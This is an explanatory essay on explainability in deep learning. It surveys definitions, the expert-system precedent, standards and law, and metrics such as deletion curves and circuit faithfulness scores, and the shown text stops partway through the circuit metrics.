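# Explainability as a qualitative attribute of AI systems, and why the successes and failures of deep learning are hard to explain

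## What it means to explain a deep learning system

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a true and usable account of why an AI system behaves as it does. The subject dates from the 1970s, and interest in it revived in the 2010s with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In deep learning, engineers train large artificial neural networks on data instead of writing rules for a program to follow. The resulting systems can forecast the weather, predict the structure of proteins and hold conversations, but people's understanding of them has lagged behind. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that progress has come mostly from large experiments and test scores, and much less from theories of how the systems work.

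### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph, and returns numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which has its own weights. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write any model of this kind as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the full set of parameters. They describe Newton's law of gravity in the same way, and treat the difference between it and a neural network as one of size and mathematical form.

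CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for image recognition research, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A classifier for it takes in 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel) and outputs a score for each class, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label. The classifier's weights start out random, so at first its labels are no better than guesses.

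Training changes the weights in small steps. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training photographs. The usual procedure, gradient descent, works out for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight the other way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule in one line:

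θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the full set of weights after t steps, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is the list of those rates of change, one for each weight, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 2, and η is 0.01, then its next value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. In practice, the training program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of photographs and repeats the step many times. Engineers choose the learning rate, the number of layers, and the spread of the random starting weights. Settings like these, which the update rule does not change, are called hyperparameters.

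### Two questions

Suppose the trained classifier labels a new photograph "ship". Someone may ask why it gave the photograph that label. Perhaps the outline of the hull raised the score for "ship", or perhaps the water around it did, and a researcher could check by painting out the water and running the classifier again. Someone else may ask why this way of training produces a classifier that gets new photographs right. That can't be answered from a single photograph, so an explanation has to draw on the training data, the architecture and the update rule. It also has to cover failures, such as what in the data or the training would make the classifier label every picture of open sea "ship".

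Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why generalisation, or good performance on data outside the training set, is puzzling in deep learning. Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly. In classical statistics, a perfect fit is a warning that the model has learned chance patterns in its sample and will perform badly on new data, yet many of these networks perform well on new data.

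Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, distinguish explaining a single output from explaining why the training method works, and doubt that the first explanation would provide the second. They propose that photographs have a regular statistical structure, with brightness changing slowly inside an object and abruptly at its edge, and that networks generalise by exploiting complicated correlations among pixels that reflect this structure. They allow that these correlations may not correspond to any category a person would recognise. If so, a researcher could know why the training method works on photographs and still be unable to explain in understandable terms why the network classified one photograph as a ship. Conversely, finding that the water in the photograph raised the score for "ship" would not explain why gradient descent arrived at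 weights that respond to water.

Most research called explainable AI concerns individual outputs, while the complaint that nobody knows why deep learning works is usually about the method.

### Transparency and understanding

Sterkenburg and colleagues also use a much smaller problem, which is to predict whether a mango on a market stall is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). A simple rule for this needs only three terms. With invented weights, it might be

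score = 4 × softness − 3 × colour − 0.5

where a score above zero means "good". A mango with softness 0.6 and colour 0.4 scores 0.7 and passes. An equally soft but browner one, with colour 0.8, scores −0.5 and fails, and anyone can see that the extra colour cost it 1.2 points. A reader can also find fault with the rule before buying any fruit. Softness only ever adds to the score, so the top mark goes to a green mango that has turned to mush.

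A researcher who has an image classifier's weights can likewise look up every number in it. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out that publishing all of a network's parameters and operations always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a widely used design for image classification, they count about 50 million parameters and about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. At one a second, reading the parameters would take nineteen months, and following the arithmetic for one image would take more than three centuries. Even reading every number would not help much, because a single weight in a network has no meaning of its own, unlike the 4 in front of "softness". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws this contrast for scientific models in general, arguing that people can inspect a symbolic model statement by statement,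 while a network's knowledge is spread across its parameters.

Transparency means access to a system's code, weights and data. The mango formula and the published network are equally transparent, but only the formula is easy to understand. Many systems are not even transparent. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of proprietary language models (networks that produce text), whose users cannot inspect their internals. Giving users access would still leave most of the difficulty of explaining these systems. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers can already record every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run, and they identify the complexity of this data as the obstacle to a theory. "Intricacy" might be a more exact word, because a network has very many interacting parts and, as Nguyen stresses, no agreed division into levels like the one that lets biologists study cells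 without tracking atoms.

### Two senses of "heuristic"

A heuristic is a rule that often works but carries no guarantee. The word applies to deep learning in two separate ways.

Explaining a deep learning system includes explaining the methods used to build it. Engineers found most of these methods by trial and error, according to Simon and colleagues, and theory still plays little part in daily practice. Nguyen writes that choosing hyperparameters takes extensive search, manual tuning and expert intuition. When an engineer prefers a learning rate of 0.01 to one of 0.1, it is often only because someone tried both and 0.01 worked better. Critics have called the field alchemy for this reason, though Nguyen notes that medicine also works with incomplete accounts of its mechanisms and is not called alchemy.

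Networks can also learn rules of thumb. Gradient descent adjusts a network to lower its loss, and a shortcut that holds throughout the training photographs lowers the loss as much as the intended rule would. Nguyen cites a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. "Grass suggests cow" is a decent rule of thumb for photographs of farms, but nobody wrote it down or checked it, and it fails on sand. Researchers have also reported learned rules of thumb inside language models.

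Neither sense implies the other. Engineers could discover by accident a training method that gives networks very reliable rules. A method derived from first principles could still produce the rule about grass if the training set included too few cows on beaches. A theory of why training works would therefore not show that the rules a particular network learned are reliable.

### Terms

An explanation is an account of why a system behaved as it did, given to someone for some purpose. A developer looking for a fault and a customer contesting a decision need different accounts. Explainability is the degree to which such accounts are available, though it is disputed whether this is a single quantity. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's parts and workings.

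Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Many treat them as synonyms, and others distinguish them in different ways. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its link to existing knowledge of the subject. By this definition, if a physicist can picture what part of a network responds to but cannot connect it to any physical quantity, the model is interpretable but not yet explainable. For Gilpin and colleagues, a description is interpretable if a person can understand it, but explainability also requires the description to be complete, meaning accurate enough to anticipate the system's behaviour across many situations. Nguyen takes interpretability to mean roughly comprehensibility and regards it as a foundation for explainability. Fashion has also influenced the choice of word. *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece,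 2018) dates machine learning researchers' preference for "interpretable" to the late 1990s. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) found no standard terminology in the field, and the definitions published in 2026 suggest that it still has none.

Faithfulness and plausibility have steadier meanings, which several recent works take from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. Suppose a program marks the regions of the ship photograph that mattered most to the classifier, and it marks the hull, which looks right to almost anyone. If the classifier was responding to the water, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the extreme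 case of writing out the full chain of functions that the network applied to its input, which would explain any prediction but be of no use to a human reader.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, and it is hard to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers can assess it only through proxies, because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They can see every weight and the arithmetic the model performs, but explanations usually use concepts such as hulls and water, so someone has to establish how the arithmetic corresponds to those concepts. Faithfulness is especially hard to check with language models, which can produce fluent and persuasive explanations of their own answers that leave out what influenced those answers.

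### Explanation in expert systems

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules obtained from human specialists, and some could explain their conclusions fairly well. The best known is MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections. When the program asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, printed in English, with the conditions already met and the one still to be settled. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reports that the rules used a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, and that the program recorded every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried. In one sample session, the physician asks why it matters whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program displays rule 37, under which a "no", together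 with three laboratory findings already established, would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. The program generated this text from the rule it was running, so the explanation could not differ from its behaviour.

These explanations could report what a program did but could not justify it, a limit their designers saw early. One MYCIN rule advised against tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that the reason (the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth) appeared nowhere in the program. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares the situation to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Clancey found that physicians, too, very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct.

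Deep learning systems lack readable rules as well as the reasons for them. People chose and named every property of the patient that MYCIN used. A network forms its own features, which are the unnamed properties of the input that its later layers use. Preece remarks that a trace of rules may or may not inform a developer or a user, while a set of network weights is unlikely to inform anyone. The reason behind the tetracycline rule was at least available in medicine and could have been added to MYCIN, whereas researchers studying a network first have to find out what the rule is.

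### Three views and four questions

Researchers disagree about how far this problem can be solved. Some think explainability covers several distinct properties and has no single scale. Others think researchers can measure the quality of explanations and so compare them. A more pessimistic view is that no explanation of a large network is both short and true.

Four questions test these views. Do measures of explanation quality agree with each other, and with what people learn from the explanations? How much of a trained network have researchers explained by studying its internals? Can theory explain why training succeeds? And when a system fails, can investigators find the cause?

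## The view that explainability is many properties under one name

An engineer who calls a model explainable might mean that she can follow its arithmetic, that she understands why training produced those weights, or only that another program can mark the parts of a photograph that affected the output. A model can have any of these properties without the others. On the view that explainability is many properties under one name, the claim that one model is more explainable than another has no definite meaning until someone specifies the property, the audience and the purpose.

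### Properties that come apart

The best-known statement of the view comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He noticed that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it was "not a monolithic concept". He separates understanding how a model works from getting useful information out of it after training. He calls the understanding "transparency", which asks for more than access to code and weights, and he finds three forms of it:

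- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The three-term formula for judging mangoes has both simulatability and decomposability, but a larger model can have one without the other. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a tree twenty questions deep can have about a million end points. A person could follow one mango through its twenty questions but couldn't hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability has two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the length of the computation.

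Linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the mango formula does, have algorithmic transparency because mathematicians can prove that their training converges to a unique solution. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and if engineers have heavily processed the inputs, it is not decomposable either. Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to understand than an unwieldy linear model or list of rules, and he rejects the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks.

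A weight with an obvious meaning can still mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those inputs the weight on vaccination partly reflects frailty.

Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, can take the form of text, pictures, accounts of what mattered to one output, or similar past cases. Lipton observes that people have none of his three forms of transparency, yet they accept explanations from each other. A doctor who supports a treatment plan by citing a similar patient may be giving a useful explanation, regardless of how her brain reached the decision. Such explanations can also mislead. Lipton mentions officials who attributed admissions decisions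 to applicants' "leadership" or "originality", which often hid racial or gender discrimination.

Other writers divide the subject differently. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes neural networks as "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, but holds that nobody can know which algorithm a trained network implements, because the algorithm develops during training. It also cites the philosopher John Zerilli's distinction between tractability, intelligibility and fathomability. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, so every working network is tractable.

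Lipton links explanation to purpose. Researchers normally evaluate a classifier using only its predictions and the correct labels, so he infers that anyone who also asks for an interpretation wants something this evaluation doesn't measure. He lists five such aims: trust, clues about causes, confidence that the model will work in new conditions, information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

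One of his cases, from a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the hospital's data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that protected them. "Asthma lowered the score" is a faithful explanation of the model's output, and a statistician checking predictions on old records would find nothing wrong with it. A doctor would find it alarming, but to understand why asthma lowered the score, she would also need to know how the hospital treated patients with asthma, which was not in the model.

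*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reads Lipton as treating interpretability as something people construct to serve their purposes, which doesn't exist independently of them. That seems too strong. Whether a particular person can work through a particular model in ten minutes is a fact, regardless of anyone's purpose. The purpose determines which of these facts matter. Lipton's own advice is compatible with this. He asks anyone who claims interpretability to fix a definition, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

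### Explanation and incomplete goals

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something they care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations in systems that serve advertisements, sort mail by postal code or help aircraft avoid collisions, because either mistakes there do little harm or long use has shown that the system works. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but not the effect of a consideration that nobody thought to include.

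The omissions vary. A safety engineer cannot list every situation in which a system might fail. A lender may want fairness but be unable to define it precisely enough to program. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a clinical system that engineers optimise to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking their drugs. A breakdown of how much each blood test contributed to one recommendation might help a doctor spot a mistyped result, but it would not expose that omission.

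They also suggest what might make two tasks need similar explanations. Preventing an error at a hospital bedside and flagging an abusive post both involve a fairly quick decision about a single case. A scientist looking for patterns in a large genetic dataset wants an account of the whole model and may have days to study it. The user's expertise matters too, as do the location and severity of the omission. Explanations differ in their basic units, which could be pixels, typical examples or concepts such as "chair". They also differ in how many units they contain, how the units fit together and how they convey uncertainty.

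Doshi-Velez and Kim sort methods of evaluation into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation to do the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a measure that a computer can calculate, such as sparsity, which means using few terms. In their view, such a measure is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, but it may also be appropriate when a method is still immature or when such experiments would be unethical. They also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, since an example can carry much more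 information than a feature.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a way to find out how many properties there are. Researchers would build a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. Researchers could then use statistical techniques to look for a small number of underlying factors. If the methods ranked in the same order on every task, a single scale would be enough to rank them, and the many-properties view would be wrong about those tasks in the most important respect. More than one scale would be needed if, for example, a method helped engineers find bugs but did little for loan applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect several factors, but they offer their list as hypotheses. They also warn that the table would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

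### Nguyen's account of deep learning

Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask what users want from a model, whereas Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks what a science of deep learning would need. In his 2026 account, he names three criteria for scientific knowledge. Results should be reproducible, meaning they survive ordinary variations such as a new implementation or a different random start. They should be predictable, meaning researchers can anticipate what a system will do before running the experiment. They should also be explainable, meaning someone can account for how and why they occur and reason about what would have happened otherwise.

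Deep learning meets these criteria unevenly. Researchers can copy each other's code and data exactly, but their conclusions about which algorithm is best often change with the experimental settings. They can also forecast the final loss of a large training run from the model size, the amount of data and the computing power. These forecasts don't explain why the loss falls as it does, so the field can become better at prediction without becoming equally good at explanation.

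One reason explanation lags, according to Nguyen, is that deep learning lacks standard levels like those of cells and atoms in biology, which makes faults hard to locate. When a language model gives a wrong date, it may be unclear whether the cause is individual neurons, interactions between layers, the course of training, the data or some mixture. Researchers therefore have no agreed way to break the problem into parts and solve them separately.

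Another obstacle is that the features have no plain meanings. Nguyen does not think complexity alone is the problem, since a large collection of molecules is complex too. But molecules have chemical formulas and electrons have mass and spin, while a network's features have no labels.

These systems are also so complex that the same behaviour has several plausible explanations, many of which researchers propose only after seeing the behaviour. Mathematical theories of causation could in principle help researchers choose among them, but Nguyen says these theories rely on simplified diagrams of causes and effects that are hard to apply to a network's low-level workings.

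Finally, engineers need explanations less than they used to. To improve a system, they once had to design a better algorithm, which took considerable understanding. Now they can often improve it with more data and computing power. The gains from scaling up have become fairly predictable, while the search for explanations remains uncertain.

Nguyen's account supports the view that explainability is many properties, because the obstacles he describes are largely separate. A researcher who named every feature in a network might still not know whether a failure came from the training data or the architecture. His point about scaling concerns engineers' incentives and would hold even if networks were easy to explain. Nguyen does not state the many-properties view outright. He calls intelligence "multifaceted" and suggests that debates about it would be clearer if each facet had its own name, but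 he says only that explainability has competing and sometimes conflicting formulations.

#### The comparison with medicine

Nguyen argues that ignorance in deep learning differs from ignorance in medicine in kind as well as amount. Lithium is one case that fits this well. Psychiatrists have prescribed it for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without a settled account of how it works. But they know what lithium is, can measure its concentration in the blood, and know to watch the patient's kidneys and thyroid, so their ignorance is confined to one part of the problem. When a language model makes a false statement, it is much harder to confine what we don't know to one part of the problem.

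However, medicine did not always have its levels. Until biologists worked out in the nineteenth century that bodies consist of cells, physicians could not trace a disease to cells. Deep learning is much younger, and its researchers may yet find useful levels. Neuroscience, which Nguyen mentions alongside medicine, fits his contrast less well, because many neurons in the cortex respond to mixtures of things and their activity is no easier to label than a network's features. Unlike physicians, researchers who study networks can also record every internal value, run the same case again and change one component at a time.

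So Nguyen seems right about the two fields as they are now, but he has not shown that the difference is permanent or that it is a difference in kind. The fields also differ in a practical way that has little to do with explanation. A controlled trial can show whether a drug helps a certain type of patient even when nobody knows how the drug works. AI developers rely on benchmarks in a similar way, but Nguyen doubts that benchmark scores are as good a guide to how a system will behave in conditions the tests did not cover.

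### Software requirements, standards and law

Software engineers distinguish what a system does from qualities such as speed, security and ease of use, which they call non-functional requirements or quality attributes. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Maximilian Köhl and colleagues, 2019) includes explainability among these qualities. *Exploring Explainability* (Larissa Chazette, Wasja Brunotte and Timo Speith, 2021) gives a fuller definition, in which a system is explainable with respect to a given aspect, addressee and context if someone or something can supply information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context.

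An explainability requirement that leaves out the addressee or the context is incomplete, just as "the bridge must be strong enough" is incomplete without a load. Once a team has specified both, it can set a measurable threshold. For example, a bank might require that nine out of ten loan officers can name the main reason for a refusal within two minutes. That threshold would suit the bank but would be meaningless for a program that helps astronomers classify galaxies.

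#### NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles for NIST:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
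- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions for which people designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can meet some of these principles and fail others. The explanation principle does not require the reasons to be correct or even intelligible. If a bird classifier is given a photograph of an apple and reports that it found no bird, it stays within its knowledge limits but reveals little about how it tells one bird from another. Phillips and colleagues also expect accuracy and meaningfulness to be in tension. Their example is a tornado warning, which tells people to take action. It explains the forecast poorly because it gives almost no detail about why forecasters issued it, but it suits a large audience that has to act quickly.

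None of the four principles has a numerical threshold, and Phillips and colleagues write that measures of explanation accuracy "may not be universal or absolute". But they suggest that a system may count as more explainable if it can produce more than one type of explanation, and they intend the principles as a first step towards measurement.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is a later and broader guide to managing the risks of AI. Its use is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. The 2023 version lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety and fairness. It describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. It sets no minimum score for either.

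#### ISO/IEC

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published the first edition of TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The definition sets no threshold, and the specification's stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on which suit which objectives.

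The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 had the same definition. It specified that a reason could be a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "ship" because of the water. "It has a hull and a mast" could be a justification, and so could count as an explanation under the draft, but it would fail NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. The draft and the NIST principles therefore differ on whether an explanation has to be faithful.

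The draft also defines behavioural accuracy as how closely the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This looks much easier to measure than whether an explanation identifies the real causes. An explanation that cites the hull could score well even if the system actually relied on the water, as long as ships kept appearing on water.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act establishes a right to explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, must provide it, not the company that built the system. The article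 sets no numerical test for whether an explanation is clear or meaningful, and it requires an explanation of the decision, in which the model's output may be only one element.

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, a European Union amendment came into force that postponed most of the rules on the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment does not change Article 86, and according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), dates it does not address stay the same. So people already have this right on paper, but the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk and those that oblige their builders to give deployers the information they would need for an explanation.

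Another clause largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Under a literal reading of these provisions, few people can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, although a court might read them differently.

### Ranking two explanations

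A small example shows why standards bodies might avoid a universal threshold. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and it has two explanations of the model's output. Explanation A lists the contributions of forty inputs. Explanation B gives three main reasons in everyday language. Invented scores from 0 to 1 rate each for faithfulness and for comprehension by the bank's customers. To get a single score, the bank chooses a weight *w* for faithfulness and gives the rest to comprehension:

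score = *w* × faithfulness + (1 − *w*) × comprehension

| | Faithfulness | Comprehension | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.565 |
| Explanation B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

An engineer looking for a fault in the model might reasonably choose weights that favour A, while a customer deciding whether to appeal might choose weights that favour B. The two explanations tie when *w* is about 0.62. The scores don't determine whether *w* should be above or below that value, so someone has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a weight.

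This proves that ranking A against B requires a purpose, but not every ranking does. An explanation that scored 0.65 for faithfulness and 0.35 for comprehension would rank below both A and B whatever the weights, because it is worse on both properties. The example also assumes that faithfulness and comprehension have been measured, so it is not evidence that they cannot be. Similarly, disagreement between buyers about which of two cars is better is no reason to doubt the figures for fuel consumption and luggage space.

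The ranking also depends on whose comprehension is measured. These comprehension scores are for the bank's customers. Among its engineers, A might score 0.90, and if B still scored 0.80, A would win with any weights. Adding the scores also assumes that more comprehension can always make up for less faithfulness. A regulator might disagree and reject any explanation with a faithfulness score below 0.75, which would rule out B however well customers understood it.

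A supporter of measurement could accept all of this and reply that the bank should state its purpose, fix its weights and audience, and then use the total. The many-properties view, at least in Lipton's version, gives no reason to object. The remaining dispute is over whether good measures of the separate parts exist, and whether a few standard purposes would cover most uses of explanations.

### Objections from philosophy

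In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan agrees that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, but her conclusion is harsher than Lipton's. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or being justified in relying on an output, and she argues that they should pursue those ends directly where they can. In her view, interpretability is only one possible solution, and people who treat its absence as the problem overlook others. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, could compare refusal rates between groups and look for bias in its training data. A hospital can rely on a diagnostic test with a good record even if its doctors cannot say how the test works.

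This argument is persuasive when people can state the goal clearly enough to test for it, which is probably true in many cases. It works less well for the incomplete goals that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. A comparison of refusal rates covers only the groups that someone thought to compare. In the pneumonia case, the predictions fitted the data, and checking them more thoroughly against the same records would not have revealed the danger. People could find it by looking at what the model had learned, without knowing in advance what to test for.

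Some purposes, however, require the explanation itself. Lipton argues that to contest automated decisions, people need reasons stated as claims that could turn out to be false, and a way to get the decision changed if the claims are false. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her because of a missed payment can show that she made the payment. Learning that the bank's refusal rates are fair overall would not help her do that. Krishnan's argument is a good reason to ask for fewer explanations, but some explanations have no obvious substitute.

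Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher make nearly the opposite objection in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They think that AI researchers have needlessly invented new notions of explanation, when four familiar accounts from the philosophy of science already apply to neural networks. In the deductive account, people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, they can deduce the label "ship" from a network's weights and mathematical operations and the pixel values of a photograph. In the statistical account, the laws only have to make the event probable. In the other two, people explain an event by describing the causal processes that led to it, or the organised parts and activities that produced it.

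Erasmus and his co-authors conclude that networks are explainable, and that making a system more complicated makes its explanation harder to understand but does not make the system less explainable. They define interpretation as producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. An interpretation can cover all or part of the original explanation, apply widely or only to a few cases, and be exact or approximate.

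Their argument is a good answer to the claim that neural networks cannot be explained even in principle. But networks most easily count as explainable under the deductive account, which also has the best-known counterexample. Someone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, yet the shadow does not explain the height. The account that requires organised parts is harder to satisfy, because researchers would first have to find parts of the network with identifiable functions.

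The proposal also shifts the original difficulty from explanation to interpretation. If the full list of a network's operations counts as an explanation, then most of what users, engineers and regulators want is interpretation, and interpretations vary in coverage, scope and exactness. The refused applicant could receive a valid deduction of her score from several million weights and still need someone to tell her about the missed payment.

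## The view that the quality of an explanation can be measured

The case for measuring each part of explainability is largely practical. A hospital can usefully require an "explainable" system in a contract only if someone can check whether the system meets the requirement. Researchers need a common test to show that a new explanation method is better than an old one. Engineers train networks by lowering a loss, so with a good score for explanations, they could train networks to improve that score too.

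Other fields have made scales for complex qualities such as health. In the early 1950s the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed scoring newborns from 0 to 2 on each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. The total leaves out much of what doctors mean by health, and two babies with the same total may need different treatment, but it helps staff quickly see which babies need help. The score was convincing partly because babies with low totals died more often. A score for explanations would need a similar link to something people care about.

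The lack of agreed criteria already causes problems in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to find the computations inside trained networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied the same model and produced contradictory explanations that each looked valid. They argue that without systematic criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or rely on personal preference.

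### Deletion and insertion curves

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the output. For a photograph, it is usually a map that ranks the pixels by importance. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores for such maps. To compute the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the photograph, starting with the ones the map ranks highest, and keeps recording the classifier's probability for the original label. If p(s) is the probability after the program has removed a fraction s of the pixels, the score is the area under the curve:

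deletion score = ∫₀¹ p(s) ds

A low deletion score is good, because the probability should fall quickly when the classifier loses the pixels it relied on. For the insertion score, where higher is better, the program starts from a heavily blurred photograph and restores the pixels in order of importance.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the label "ship" with probability 0.9. One map ranks the water highest and another ranks the hull highest. The deletion curves might look like this, with invented numbers:

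| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Hull first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.525 |

The water map gets the better score, although most people would find the hull map more convincing. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a measure that could give this result. A common alternative was to check whether the map's highlights fell inside a box a person had drawn around the object. They point out that if a classifier recognised a car by the road beneath it, a map that correctly marked the road would score badly on that test.

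The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. If a program restores an oval region of the image on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon. Blurring prevents most such errors, but a good classifier can often identify the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used blur for insertion and a constant colour for deletion.

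A photograph full of blank patches is also unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall partly because the picture is unusual. A test called ROAR deals with this by retraining the classifier on the altered photographs, but the result applies to the retrained classifier rather than the original. All three tests remain in use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a guide to explaining models that analyse tissue images, recommends insertion and deletion scores or ROAR for checking the faithfulness of maps made with the RISE method.

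### Scores for circuits

Other measures apply to explanations of a network's internals. A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers believe carries out a specific computation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads, components that move information between words.

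They measure performance with F, the average amount by which the raw score for the right name exceeds the raw score for the wrong one. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56. To find F(C) for a circuit C, they knock out the attention heads outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. If C∖K means the circuit after they also knock out a set of its parts K, their criteria are:

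- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is some K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

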